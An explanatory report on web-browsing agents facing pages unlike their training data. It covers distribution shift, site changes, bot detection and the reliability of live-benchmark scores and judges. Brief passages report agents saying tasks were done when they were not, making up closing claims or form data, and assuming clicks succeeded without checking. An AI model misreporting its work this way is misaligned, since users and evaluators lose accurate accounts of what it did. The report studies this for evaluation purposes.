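# Web-browsing agents on pages they were never trained on

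## What is a web-browsing agent, and when is a page new to it?

A web-browsing agent, or web agent for short, is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating a web browser, together with the software that connects the model to the browser. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent loads pages, clicks, types and submits forms until it marks the task as complete. Most web agents today run on a large language model, often one that also accepts images. The web holds far more pages than any set of training tasks could cover, and site owners keep redesigning them, so an agent in ordinary use often lands on pages unlike those it was trained on. A wrong click can also take the agent to a page that appears in no successful training example.

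### One order, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a desk lamp that costs less than $40 and will arrive by Friday. The agent starts on a shop's home page and receives a description of that page, called an observation. The rule that picks the agent's next action is called the policy, and here it is a language model. The model's first action is to type "desk lamp" into the search box and press Enter. The software carries this out and sends the model a new observation, this time of the results page. The agent then opens the page of a promising lamp, finds that it would arrive on Monday, goes back, and opens another that would arrive on Thursday. It puts that lamp in the basket, picks the delivery option that gets it there by Friday, pays, and reports the order number to the user. The full sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory.

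Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, describe the same cycle as a loop of action and observation that runs until the agent judges the task complete. Test software usually also limits the number of steps. The limit in the paper's experiments was 15 steps, and an attempt that went over it counted as a failure.

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) generate shopping tasks in which some wrong products match the right one in title, price and category on the results page. They differ in details such as delivery policy, which appear only on each product's own page. An agent that buys straight from the results may therefore order the wrong product without seeing any sign of a problem.

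The model operates the browser only through another program. In the setup described in Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for a tool that lets the company's Claude models work on web pages, the model sends a request such as "click this element", and the developer's application runs it and returns the result. The model may also send several actions at once, such as clicking the search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. The application runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because the model planned the later actions for the case where the earlier ones worked.

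An agent can also skip the checking. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, which covers a related tool for whole desktops, warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result. If the click on "Friday delivery" did not register and the agent does not check, the lamp will arrive on Monday instead.

### What the agent receives, and what it can do

An observation can take three forms, which many agents combine. The page's code (HTML) is the most detailed. The accessibility tree, which browsers produce for screen readers, is a text outline of the page's elements and their roles. The purchase button might appear there as a single line with the word "button", the label "Add to basket" and a reference number. A screenshot is the picture a person would see. Some systems draw numbered marks on the screenshot so that the model can refer to an element by its number.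 *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark for web agents in languages with few digital resources, does this for its visual tasks, giving every link and form the same number in the picture as in the text. The agent in *Weblica* (2026) gets only a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels and the page's address, and it acts by giving coordinates.

Which form works better can depend on the model. Enomoto and colleagues compared the forms on 330 workplace tasks, such as filling in forms and sorting lists, on the business platform ServiceNow. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the page code took about 56,700 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per step, and the accessibility tree about 6,700. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 completed 73.3% of the tasks with the code and 55.8% with the tree. The small open model gpt-oss-20b did better with the tree, completing 46.4% of the tasks, compared with 27.6% with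 the code. Part of the reason seems to be that the code included information on which elements overlap, and the stronger models made fewer clicks that landed on something in front of the target. The weaker model more often named elements that did not exist when it was given the longer input.

How unfamiliar a page is to an agent depends on the form in which the agent receives it. For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt websites in the styles of several eras of the web. The oldest versions are visually awkward, with search boxes at the bottom of the page and long articles without a table of contents. But their code and accessibility trees are simpler than those of modern versions, which can make them easier for an agent that works from text.

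A web-browsing agent can usually click, type, press a key, scroll, choose from a menu, go back, open an address, switch tabs and wait, as a person can. Another action ends the task and returns an answer. The model specifies where to click by giving either an element's reference or a position in pixels. Anthropic recommends references where the accessibility tree is usable, because they still work when the layout shifts, and coordinates for content the tree does not describe, such as drawings on a canvas or embedded video. References expire when a page changes substantially. If the model then uses an old one, the application should return an error, and the model has to read the page again.

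### The loop in symbols

Researchers usually write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. The notation here follows Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, with *x* for the user's instruction and *t* for the step:

- sₜ is the hidden state, everything true of the site and the browser at step *t*, whether or not the agent can see it.
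- oₜ is the observation, the part of the state that reaches the agent.
- aₜ is the action.
- P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the transition, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action.
- Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) is the history up to the present observation.
- π(aₜ | x, Hₜ) is the policy, which gives the probability of each action in the light of the instruction and the history.

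Researchers differ on what belongs in the state. *WebOperator* (2025) divides it into a persistent part, such as cookies and data on the server, and a temporary part, such as the elements of the loaded page, the scroll position and the open tabs. In the lamp example, the stock level is persistent and a half-completed search is temporary. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project on training environments, defines the state as the application's database alone. Under that definition, redesigning the shop's pages changes how the state appears to the agent but not the state itself. The wider definition is more convenient for asking when a page is new, because an agent sees pages and never the database.

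*STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) notes that pages change unpredictably as well as in response to the agent's actions. For example, the last Friday delivery slot can be taken while the agent is still comparing lamps.

In practice, hardly any agent uses the whole of Hₜ, because a few dozen page descriptions would fill the model's input. Savadikar and colleagues replace the history with a compact memory that the model writes at each step. They found that models trained to rewrite such a memory tended to delete facts they needed later. The models also tended to delete the site's error messages, so they repeated mistakes. Other agents keep the latest page and their own earlier responses. In both cases, much of the policy's input is text it produced earlier.

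### Where the competence comes from

Most of a web agent's abilities come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and often images, from a vast collection. In doing so, it learns what a basket is, what "dispatched within 24 hours" implies and how HTML is structured. Developers then train the model to act, using behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence.

Behaviour cloning trains a model to copy the actions in recorded successful trajectories. For example, a person or a stronger model orders a hundred lamps, and the model being trained learns to predict each action from what came before it. The method is simple and stable, but Pandya and colleagues point out that flawless recordings give the model no examples of recovering from a mistake. The model also does not learn when to give up.

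In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Savadikar and colleagues had the model attempt each task several times, gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and favoured the attempts that scored above the group's average. The attempts were unstable when they started directly from a general-purpose model, so they first gave it supervised training on recorded trajectories. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment for a model it calls state-of-the-art on computer use and browsing.

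Reinforcement learning also requires an agent to repeat the same task thousands of times from the same starting point. Pandya and colleagues explain that this isn't possible on the live web because real sites do not reset, they throttle automated visitors, and they do not let developers check their records to see whether an order went through. Developers therefore build imitation sites, and much of an agent's practice in using websites may come from these.

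### Two ways for a page to be unfamiliar

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model learned from and those it meets in use. An agent's own actions partly determine which situations it meets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, made this precise for programs that learn by copying an expert. They consider the distribution of states that a given policy visits, averaged over the steps of the task. Ordinary supervised training keeps errors low on the states the expert visited, but once the learner acts alone, it faces the states that its own actions produce.

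On the web the sites change as well, so it helps to keep both in the notation. Let d(π, W) be the distribution of states that policy π visits on websites W. Let π₀ be whoever produced the training trajectories and W₀ the sites as they then stood. The whole shift is the difference between d(π₀, W₀) and d(π, W), and it splits in two:

- From d(π₀, W₀) to d(π₀, W), the world has changed. The shop has moved its delivery options into a pop-up, or the user has sent the agent to a different shop. Even the original demonstrator would meet unfamiliar pages.
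- From d(π₀, W) to d(π, W), the site is the same and the actor is different. This part is policy-induced shift. The agent has clicked "Add to basket" twice, and now faces a basket with two lamps in it, which no demonstration contained.

The middle term is hypothetical, since nobody sends the original demonstrators back to every altered site, and a real failure mixes the two parts. A renamed button causes a wrong click, which leads to a page that would have been unfamiliar to the agent even on the old site. The split still matters in practice, because demonstrations on more shops reduce the first part but may do little about the second. In reinforcement learning, π₀ is an earlier version of the agent, so the training states include pages its mistakes led to. This addresses the second part directly, but only for the sites the agent practised on.

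The agent's past actions also affect its later decisions, because they are part of the history it reads. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings of a human driver. In the recordings, the previous action almost always predicts the present one, so the car learns to repeat its last action. After one mistaken touch of the brake, it keeps braking. A web agent that reads its own earlier actions can be misled in the same way. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect in agents that call software tools rather than browse, where one altered response enters the history and affects every later decision. This is why mistakes can multiply faster than the number of steps.

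### "Never trained on" is a matter of degree

A general model has already been trained on a great deal of text before it visits the lamp shop. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text and more than a billion images, some of them interleaved with text from websites. But a crawled page records only what the page contained, not what happened when someone pressed the button. Anthropic also states that its crawler respects paywalls, password protection and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors), so the crawl is more likely to contain the lamp's product page than the checkout behind the login.

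The same model may have learned from demonstrations on another shop's site and practised on a simulated version of a third, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the checkout page is new to it. A model can also learn how to act from software very different from the pages it later uses. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude had learned to use a computer by training on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and had generalised from them faster than its developers expected.

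Outsiders can seldom tell how much a given model has seen in training. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6's training data in broad terms, as public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. European Union law requires a public summary of training content, and the official template calls for the top 10% of the domain names a provider has scraped, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 lists kinds of site, such as technical documentation and reference sites, instead of individual domains. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab examined 80 such summaries and found vagueness and gaps.

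Imitation sites make it even harder to say whether a page is new to an agent. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025) reports that a start-up built a near-perfect copy of United Airlines' website to train agents, and renamed it "Fly Unified" after the airline's lawyers objected. United's real site would hardly be new to a model trained on the copy, even though the model had never visited it. Researchers call a test zero-shot when the model had no training on the benchmark's own tasks or sites, but for a closed model they are usually assuming this.

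### Recorded pages, replicas and live sites

Researchers test web agents in three settings. A recorded-page test stores the pages from a person's session, has the agent choose the next action on each, and compares that choice with what the person did. The test takes few resources and is repeatable, but the next stored page appears even after a wrong answer, so policy-induced shift never arises. Spencer and colleagues note that error on held-out demonstrations often diverges dramatically from performance once the learner acts for itself. A replica benchmark runs on self-hosted copies or imitations of websites. The agent's mistakes affect what happens next, and researchers can reset the site, change one feature at a time and check the result in the database. However, these benchmarks cover few sites, which don't change unless someone alters them on purpose, as Ishmam and Marino did. A live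 benchmark uses real websites as they are that day. This gives it more variety, but nobody controls what changes between two runs, and researchers usually rely on a model to judge the result from screenshots. Pandya and colleagues add that live benchmarks are almost entirely limited to tasks that don't require logging in. Researchers can have an agent find a lamp that arrives by Friday, but they can rarely let it place the order.

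## In what ways do live pages differ from the pages an agent learned on?

At every step of the lamp order, the agent has to know what to do next, find the right element on the page, and get its click or keystroke to take effect. A live page can interfere with any of these, and each problem needs a different fix. Better page reading helps an agent that overlooks the basket button, but not one that clicks the button while a banner covers it.

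### Six kinds of difference

A shop the agent has never visited may hide delivery dates until the customer enters a postcode, and an agent that has only seen dates on product pages won't know to enter one. Unusual code can also keep the agent from finding an element. Yutori's *the bitter lesson for web agents*, a company blog post, gives the example of the citation button on arXiv, a site for research papers. The open-source agent Browser Use runs a script to list clickable elements, and the script left out the button because the site's developers had coded it as a generic piece of text. An agent that works only from that list cannot select the button.

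A redesign of a familiar shop mainly affects how an agent finds elements on the page. Ishmam and Marino rebuilt a shop in the styles of several eras, and the average number of interactive elements per page ranged from 4.4 to 34.7 across the versions. If a redesign also moves the delivery options from the product page to the checkout, the steps for placing an order change too.

A page's content can change even when its design stays the same. The lamp may sell out, or its price may rise to $42. The agent can still find and click everything, but the procedure it learned no longer leads to an acceptable lamp, so it has to choose another or report that none qualifies. Content changes can also make a test's reference answers outdated. When *WebFovea* (2026) tried an agent on 100 live tasks, 13 had reference answers that no longer matched the site or used a different definition.

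Two people can also open the same address at the same moment and receive different pages. Site owners vary pages by region, language, device and account, and they run A/B tests, which show a new design to a random share of visitors. A German version of the shop changes the labels the agent looks for. A new customer must fill in an address form that a returning customer doesn't see, which changes the procedure. In Europe, a cookie-consent banner may cover the search box and intercept the agent's click. These differences make failures hard to reproduce, because a second attempt may get a different version of the page.

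Some faults on live pages last less than a second. *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a form on the travel site Agoda where a customer picks the ages of two children from drop-down menus. When the second menu opens, the first menu's options can remain briefly in the page's code. A script looking for "7 years old" may pick the option in the first menu, which disappears before the script can click it, so the action fails even though the procedure is right. Network and server faults, which *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath) adds to existing tests, can also make a correct click on "Add to basket" fail.

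The last kind depends on who is visiting. If the shop's software decides that the visitor is a program, it may return an error or a CAPTCHA in place of the search results. The search box is then missing, the learned procedure does not apply, and the agent may be unable to complete the check. (Pages written to deceive agents are a separate danger.)

### How often websites change

Older measurements suggest that most pages change little and a few change a lot. The survey *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019) cites a study from 2000 of 720,000 pages on 270 sites, in which about 65% of the pages did not change at all. *Changes in Webpage Structure over Time* (Dontcheva, Drucker and colleagues, 2007) followed some 12,000 pages on 20 sites for five months. Structure hardly changed on low-traffic sites. High-traffic sites changed more, mostly in minor ways, though some had a drastic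 change every couple of months.

In *The Web Changes Everything* (2009), Adar, Teevan and colleagues crawled 55,000 pages chosen to reflect how people visit the web. A mean of 84.3% of a page's elements survived five weeks, and the median was 99.8%, according to Princeton University's lecture notes *Characteristics of change for Web pages*. The typical page therefore kept nearly all its elements, while a minority of pages lost many.

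An order runs through several pages, however, and a change to any one of them can break it. More recent evidence on whole tasks comes from Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of people's recorded actions on 2,350 tasks across 137 real websites. *WebCanvas* (2024) revisited 780 of the tasks about a year later and found that 96 had expired, even though it had left out tasks that mentioned specific dates. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that 47% of the earlier tasks it examined were invalid or had outdated reference trajectories.

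Zhang and colleagues turned the Mind2Web recordings into scripts and ran the longest one for each of 120 sites in late 2024. All 120 failed. The researchers repaired every script, but about six months later 81.7% of them failed again.

The results differ so much partly because *WebCanvas* tested whether a task was still possible, while Zhang and colleagues tested whether the exact recorded steps still worked. A task can usually still be done after the recorded steps stop working. Long scripts also have more steps that can fail. If each step independently had a 90% chance of still working after six months, a 15-step script would have about a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵).

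### What breaks a script, and what still breaks an agent

Software testers have dealt with this problem for much longer than agent developers have. They record a person's clicks and typing as a script, then replay the script on each new version of a website to check that the site still works. The script finds each element through a locator, such as its ID or its position in the page's code.

For *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (2016), a master's thesis that also led to a paper with Gregg Rothermel and Paolo Tonella, Mouna Hammoudi took eight web applications and wrote tests for the earliest version of each. Hammoudi ran the tests on the next version, noted what broke, repaired it and moved on, through 453 versions in all. In one case, developers had renamed a text field from "user_name" to "AdminUsername", and the test could no longer find it. The 1,065 breakages fell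 into five groups:

| What broke | Share of breakages | How it might look in the lamp order |
|---|---|---|
| A locator no longer leads to its element | 73.6% | The search box has a new ID |
| A value is missing or no longer valid | 15.2% | The delivery menu no longer offers Friday |
| A pop-up appears or disappears | 5.0% | A confirmation box follows "Add to basket" |
| A page reload starts or stops happening | 3.6% | Choosing a colour now reloads the page |
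| The session lasts longer or shorter | 2.6% | The shop logs the customer out sooner |

Newer tools have not removed the main cause. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura and Mehboob, 2026) reproduced 449 locator breaks in just four open-source projects that use the current testing frameworks Cypress or Playwright.

A language-model agent avoids most locator breakages because it reads the page afresh and picks the element that fits its purpose. It can still use a search box whose ID has changed if the box looks like a search box. Zhang and colleagues' repair experiment supports this. They gave OpenAI's o3 the 98 scripts that had failed a second time, each with the error message, the failing line and an annotated screenshot. With up to five attempts per script, o3 repaired about four-fifths of them, including 46 of the 50 broken by incidental interface changes and 10 of the 12 broken by workflow changes.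 An agent in the middle of an order may not get five tries, though today's models are also much stronger than o3.

The model repaired none of the seven failures that came from timing, pop-ups, third-party content, or duplicated and deeply nested elements. Seven is a tiny sample, but there is good reason to expect agents to have the same problems. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that agents typically act through a framework such as Playwright or through Chrome's own control interface. A better model does not change how that software clicks. In the first round of Zhang and colleagues' study, the automation framework contributed to the failure of 66 of the 120 scripts, for example by treating a button as ready when something was covering it. Agents also face session limits, and an agent that thinks for several seconds at each step may be more likely than a script to hit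 them.

An agent can handle a missing value better or worse than a script. When Friday disappears from the delivery menu, a script stops with an error. An agent can look for another lamp that would arrive in time, but it can also choose Saturday and complete the wrong order.

### How a site can recognise an agent

Wang and colleagues built a website that records how its visitors behave, and had seven agents and 56 students use it to book a flight, shop for a product and reply in a forum. Five agents were commercial: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the agent in its Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open source. Each agent did 1,000 runs, and the students did 546 in total. Every agent could complete all three tasks, so they differed in how they did them.

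The clearest sign of an agent was its mouse pointer, which in every case simply appeared at the spot it clicked, whereas a person's travels across the page. The agents also scrolled in jumps. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text, while Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus sent separate keystrokes, on average between 1 and 10 milliseconds apart. Claude normally filled a whole field at once, but switched to keystrokes when instructed to type. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Skyvern repeatedly typed a phrase, deleted it and typed an equivalent one, and ChatGPT Agent pasted with the Windows shortcut even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac.

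The researchers then trained a classifier to decide which of the seven agents, or a human, had produced each visit. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its identifications that were right with the share of each kind of visit it correctly identified, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.82 using only the browser's technical details, such as screen size and fonts, and 0.999 using only behaviour. It made no errors on the test data when it used both.

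The classifier was worse at recognising agents on tasks it had not seen. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score from behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. The tasks call for different kinds of interaction, so distribution shift affects the classifier just as it affects agents. F1 also falls when the classifier mistakes one agent for another, so the drop does not measure how often an agent would pass for a person.

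With the browser details included, the score on unseen tasks stayed at 0.93 or higher. That may be too favourable, because those details largely reflected the machines the agents ran on, and the students used their own computers. An agent running in a customer's everyday browser could have the same browser fingerprint as the customer.

### When the site blocks or challenges the agent

Real defences are less thorough than this classifier. Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, and only Manus could not complete the tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself.

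Blocking is still common. For *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann visited the home pages of 10,000 popular sites in early 2026 with four automated browser set-ups. About 7% of the sites refused three of the set-ups, and 15% refused the fourth, a version of Chromium running without a visible window. The researchers attributed the blocking to bot detection on 82% of the blocked sites. They connected from a data centre, which tends to raise suspicion, so an agent on a home connection might fare better. But they loaded only home pages, and *Broken Gates* (2026) points out that bot checks cluster on pages with forms, such as sign-up and login. An agent shopping for a lamp may therefore not meet a check until it tries to buy one.

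The same bot check can stop one agent and let another through. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, ran six agents on test sites with different defences. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got through every defence when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. ChatGPT Agent passed a CAPTCHA that stopped most of the others, but it got stuck at Cloudflare's Turnstile check, where the verification page never finished loading. It then either gave up or tried something else.

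Human visitors got through all these defences. A person recording a demonstration at home would therefore mostly record the shop's ordinary pages, and an agent trained on that recording would have no example of a verification page that never ends. The agent could still be blocked even if it copied the person's decisions perfectly, because the site may be reacting to the network address or to how the software types, and the model usually controls neither. Demonstrations from more shops would also lack these pages unless people recorded them through the agent's own browser and connection.

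A block can also look like an ordinary fault. Gundelach and colleagues found 110 blocked sites on the network of Akamai, a large hosting and security company, and 103 of them returned pages with no sign of which defence was responsible. An agent that mistakes such a page for a temporary server error may keep retrying a site that will always block it.

Researchers often exclude sites that block agents from their tests. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed 20 of the 300 tasks in the live benchmark Online-Mind2Web because the nine sites they used blocked its network. Zhang and colleagues left out 17 sites that had closed or still required verification. Scores on the remaining tasks therefore measure how agents perform on sites they can access.

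## How well do current agents do on live websites, and can the scores be trusted?

In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 93% on Online-Mind2Web, 33.5% on Odysseys and 6.5% on ClawBench, all live-website benchmarks. Online-Mind2Web has fairly short tasks, such as finding job adverts that meet certain conditions. Odysseys has long tasks that cross several sites. In ClawBench, the agent has to place an order, book an appointment or submit an application. The tests also used different judges and different software around the model, so the tasks may not explain the whole spread.

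### From WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web

For some time the most widely used live benchmark was WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon, Google Flights and Coursera. Its creators reported 57% for their best agent in 2024. By early 2025, reported scores for Browser Use, Skyvern, Google's Project Mariner and OpenAI's Operator were all between 83% and 91%, according to a comparison in *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026).

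Many tasks in the WebVoyager benchmark need little use of a website. *An Illusion of Progress?* tested a simple program that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. The program solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks.

The same researchers built Online-Mind2Web, a stricter test with 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. Just over half the tasks come unchanged from Mind2Web, the 2023 collection of people's recorded tasks, and the rest are adapted or new. The test leaves out ambiguous tasks, tasks that had become impossible, and sites with strong protection against bots. A task is easy if a person needed up to 5 steps, medium if they needed 6 to 10, and hard if they needed 11 or more. Each agent started on the right site and was told not to use Google. The simple search program solved only 22% of a sample of these tasks.

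At least two people checked every run by six agents. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four completed between 28% and 31%. They included Browser Use, which had reported 89% on WebVoyager, and SeeAct, a much simpler agent from early 2024. More than half of Operator's errors came from search filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range.

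Checking runs by hand takes too much labour to repeat for every new agent, so the researchers built an automatic judge, WebJudge. It uses a language model in three steps. The model first lists what the task requires, which for the desk lamp would be a price under $40 and delivery by Friday. It then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those above a threshold. Finally, it uses the requirements, the selected screenshots and the agent's actions to decide whether the run succeeded. WebJudge ignores the agent's closing message because agents sometimes report things there that never happened. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with the human verdict on 85.7% of runs. WebVoyager's judge, which does read the closing message, agreed with the human verdict on 78.7% when it used the same model.

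### Scores in 2026

Reported scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen a great deal since then. Steel.dev, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, keeps a list that includes 93% for GPT-5.4, from OpenAI's launch announcement, and 97% for Browser Use's cloud agent. OpenAI did not publish the runs behind its figure, and Browser Use scored its own agent with a judge it designed itself. Two other entries at about 90%, one of them based on Claude Opus 4.6, come with all 300 results, so outsiders can check them.

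The main independent measurements are older and much lower. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project based at Princeton University, tested 12 models in two agent programs, SeeAct and Browser Use. OpenAI's GPT-5 in SeeAct scored highest, at 42.3%. The project's *Online Mind2Web* page lists 32.0% for GPT-5 in Browser Use. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better in Browser Use than in SeeAct, so neither program is better for every model. Each combination was run only once on 300 tasks, and chance alone can move a score of about 40% by five or six points either way. The project has paused adding new models, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the scores above 90%.

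Companies do not always report success rates on live sites for their newest models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that tasks from Mind2Web took about half as long as with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because the software around the model was faster, but it gave no success rate. It did report 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, but that score includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work without internet access.

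The strongest recent evidence that agents can operate a browser comes from office software. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026), agents edited files in a real OneDrive folder through the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. A program then checked each saved file item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks. Most of the points they lost came from two tasks that involved following a drawn line, and Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50.

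Artificial Analysis audited seven models and found that misread screens caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and three other models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. The agents rarely noticed their errors. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and didn't mention any limit.

The 98% doesn't settle how well agents do on unfamiliar pages, for two reasons. First, it is an average with partial credit, so an agent that gets 49 of 50 cells right scores 98% on a task that a pass-or-fail test would count as failed. Second, Excel, Word and PowerPoint are among the most widely documented programs, so a model's training data probably includes thousands of explanations of their menus, but not thousands of explanations of a small shop's checkout.

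### Long tasks

In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) test agents on the kind of browsing that takes a person through many pages. They had 248 people in the United States and Britain label their own browsing histories, then used GPT-5.4 to join related sessions into longer tasks. They wrote or generated further tasks and checked them by hand, for a total of 200. In one task, the agent must find ten knee surgeons in New York whose own profile pages mention certain operations, enter all ten in a spreadsheet, and leave every profile open in a tab. The tasks run on the live web but avoid purchases and other lasting effects.

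Each task has between 3 and 12 written requirements, and a model checks them one at a time. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the launch in April 2026, met 68.9% of the requirements on average and completed 44.5% of the tasks in full. GPT-5.4 completed 33.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 31.0%. The best open-weight model, Qwen-3.5-9B, completed 13.5%.

Opus 4.6's success rate fell steeply as tasks got harder, which the average doesn't show. It completed 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones, which make up more than half of the set. The limit of 100 steps per task caused some of that drop. Opus 4.6 reached the limit on 39% of tasks, often because it kept gathering information and never started on the document it was supposed to produce. It completed many more tasks when Jang and colleagues doubled the limit. By contrast, on four of the seven tasks where GPT-5.4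 scored zero, it wrote a sensible plan and then stopped after a few steps or none.

Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, including Opus 5.5, the model in the office test, so 44.5% probably understates what the best agents can do now. Also, most of the failures at launch happened because agents budgeted their effort poorly. An agent that used all hundred steps reading about baseball stadiums, for example, may have had no trouble with any single page.

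### Tasks that change something

Most live benchmarks stop before the final click to avoid placing real orders. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes that click. A person first completes each task and identifies the message that the browser sends to the site at the last step, such as the one that places the order. When an agent later attempts the task, the test software blocks that message, so the agent can shop on the real site and fill in the real checkout form without placing an order.

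The benchmark has 153 tasks on 144 sites, from buying skincare products to submitting a rental application. Eight models attempted them using the same agent software, OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks (33.3%), followed by Qwen 3.5 (26.1%) and GLM-5 (24.2%). There were 68 tasks that no model completed, although a person had completed each one, typically in about four and a half minutes.

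GPT-5.4's 6.5% score is weak evidence of how well it can use a website. It made a median of about four browser actions per run, compared with about 61 for Sonnet 4.6, and it often ended the attempt itself. Different software or instructions might have kept it going.

The researchers read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs closely and labelled the causes, sometimes more than one for a run:

| What went wrong | Runs |
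|---|---|
| The site's bot protection stopped the agent | 8 |
| The agent stopped before submitting | 7 |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| The agent chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| The agent repeated actions on a changing page until time ran out | 3 |
| The agent made up information for a form | 2 |

In one run, the agent put a cleanser and a serum in the basket and went to the checkout, but the run ended when it was halfway through typing the street address. In another, a customer wanted one order of 20 chicken nuggets with a burger. The agent said both items were correct, but then sent a checkout message without the basket's identifier, so the order would have failed.

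Steel.dev's *ClawBench* page still listed 33.3% as the best score on ClawBench in June 2026. That is weak evidence that progress has stalled, because hardly anyone outside the original team had submitted results. The *ClawBench* leaderboard from TIGER-Lab, a research group behind the test, also covers a newer set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms. Its one listed agent sent the right kind of final message in 48.5% of runs, but the message had the right contents in only 18.5%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be filling in the details correctly, even after the agent reaches the final step.

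Web Bench, a 2025 benchmark from the companies Halluminate and Skyvern, produced similar results. Agents did better on tasks that only required reading than on tasks that changed data, such as logging in or filling in forms.

### Who decides whether a run succeeded

Different judges can give the same agent quite different scores. Yutori, which makes an agent called Navigator, had four agents attempt Online-Mind2Web under the same settings and published both human and WebJudge results, which Steel.dev lists:

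| Agent | Success rate by human judgement | Success rate by WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

WebJudge gave three of the four agents lower scores than human judges did, and the fourth a higher one. Claude 4.5 ranked last by human judgement but second by WebJudge. WebJudge's scores also depend on the model it runs on. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Operator scored 61.3% by human judgement, 71.8% by WebJudge with GPT-4o, and 58.3% by WebJudge with o4-mini.

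Developers usually defend a judge by citing its rate of agreement with people, but a high rate can mean very little when most runs fail. If an agent succeeds 8% of the time, a judge that fails every run without looking will agree with people 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each of them passes a run:

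κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

ClawBench shows how much difference correcting for chance agreement can make. Its judge is an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that compares each run with the human example. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that it agreed with a human reviewer on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. The kappa works out at about 0.85 for Sonnet 4.6, which is very good, but slightly below zero for GPT-5.4. Of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the judge passed 10 and the reviewer passed 13, but they disagreed on 23, so they had no passes in common. Their success rates, 6.5% and 8.5%, are close only because the disagreements largely cancelled out.

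ClawBench's pass count also depends on a judgement about where a run may end. Across the eight models, about 215 runs passed, but the software caught a final message in only 111. At least 104 runs must therefore have passed under a rule that lets an agent stop earlier in certain cases, such as when something blocks it after it has done everything else. On the newer set of tasks, a run needs both the right final message and the judge's approval to pass.

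A judge's errors also change how far apart agents appear to be. Let *p* be an agent's true success rate, *β* the share of its successes that the judge wrongly fails, and *α* the share of its failures that the judge wrongly passes. The measured rate *m* is then

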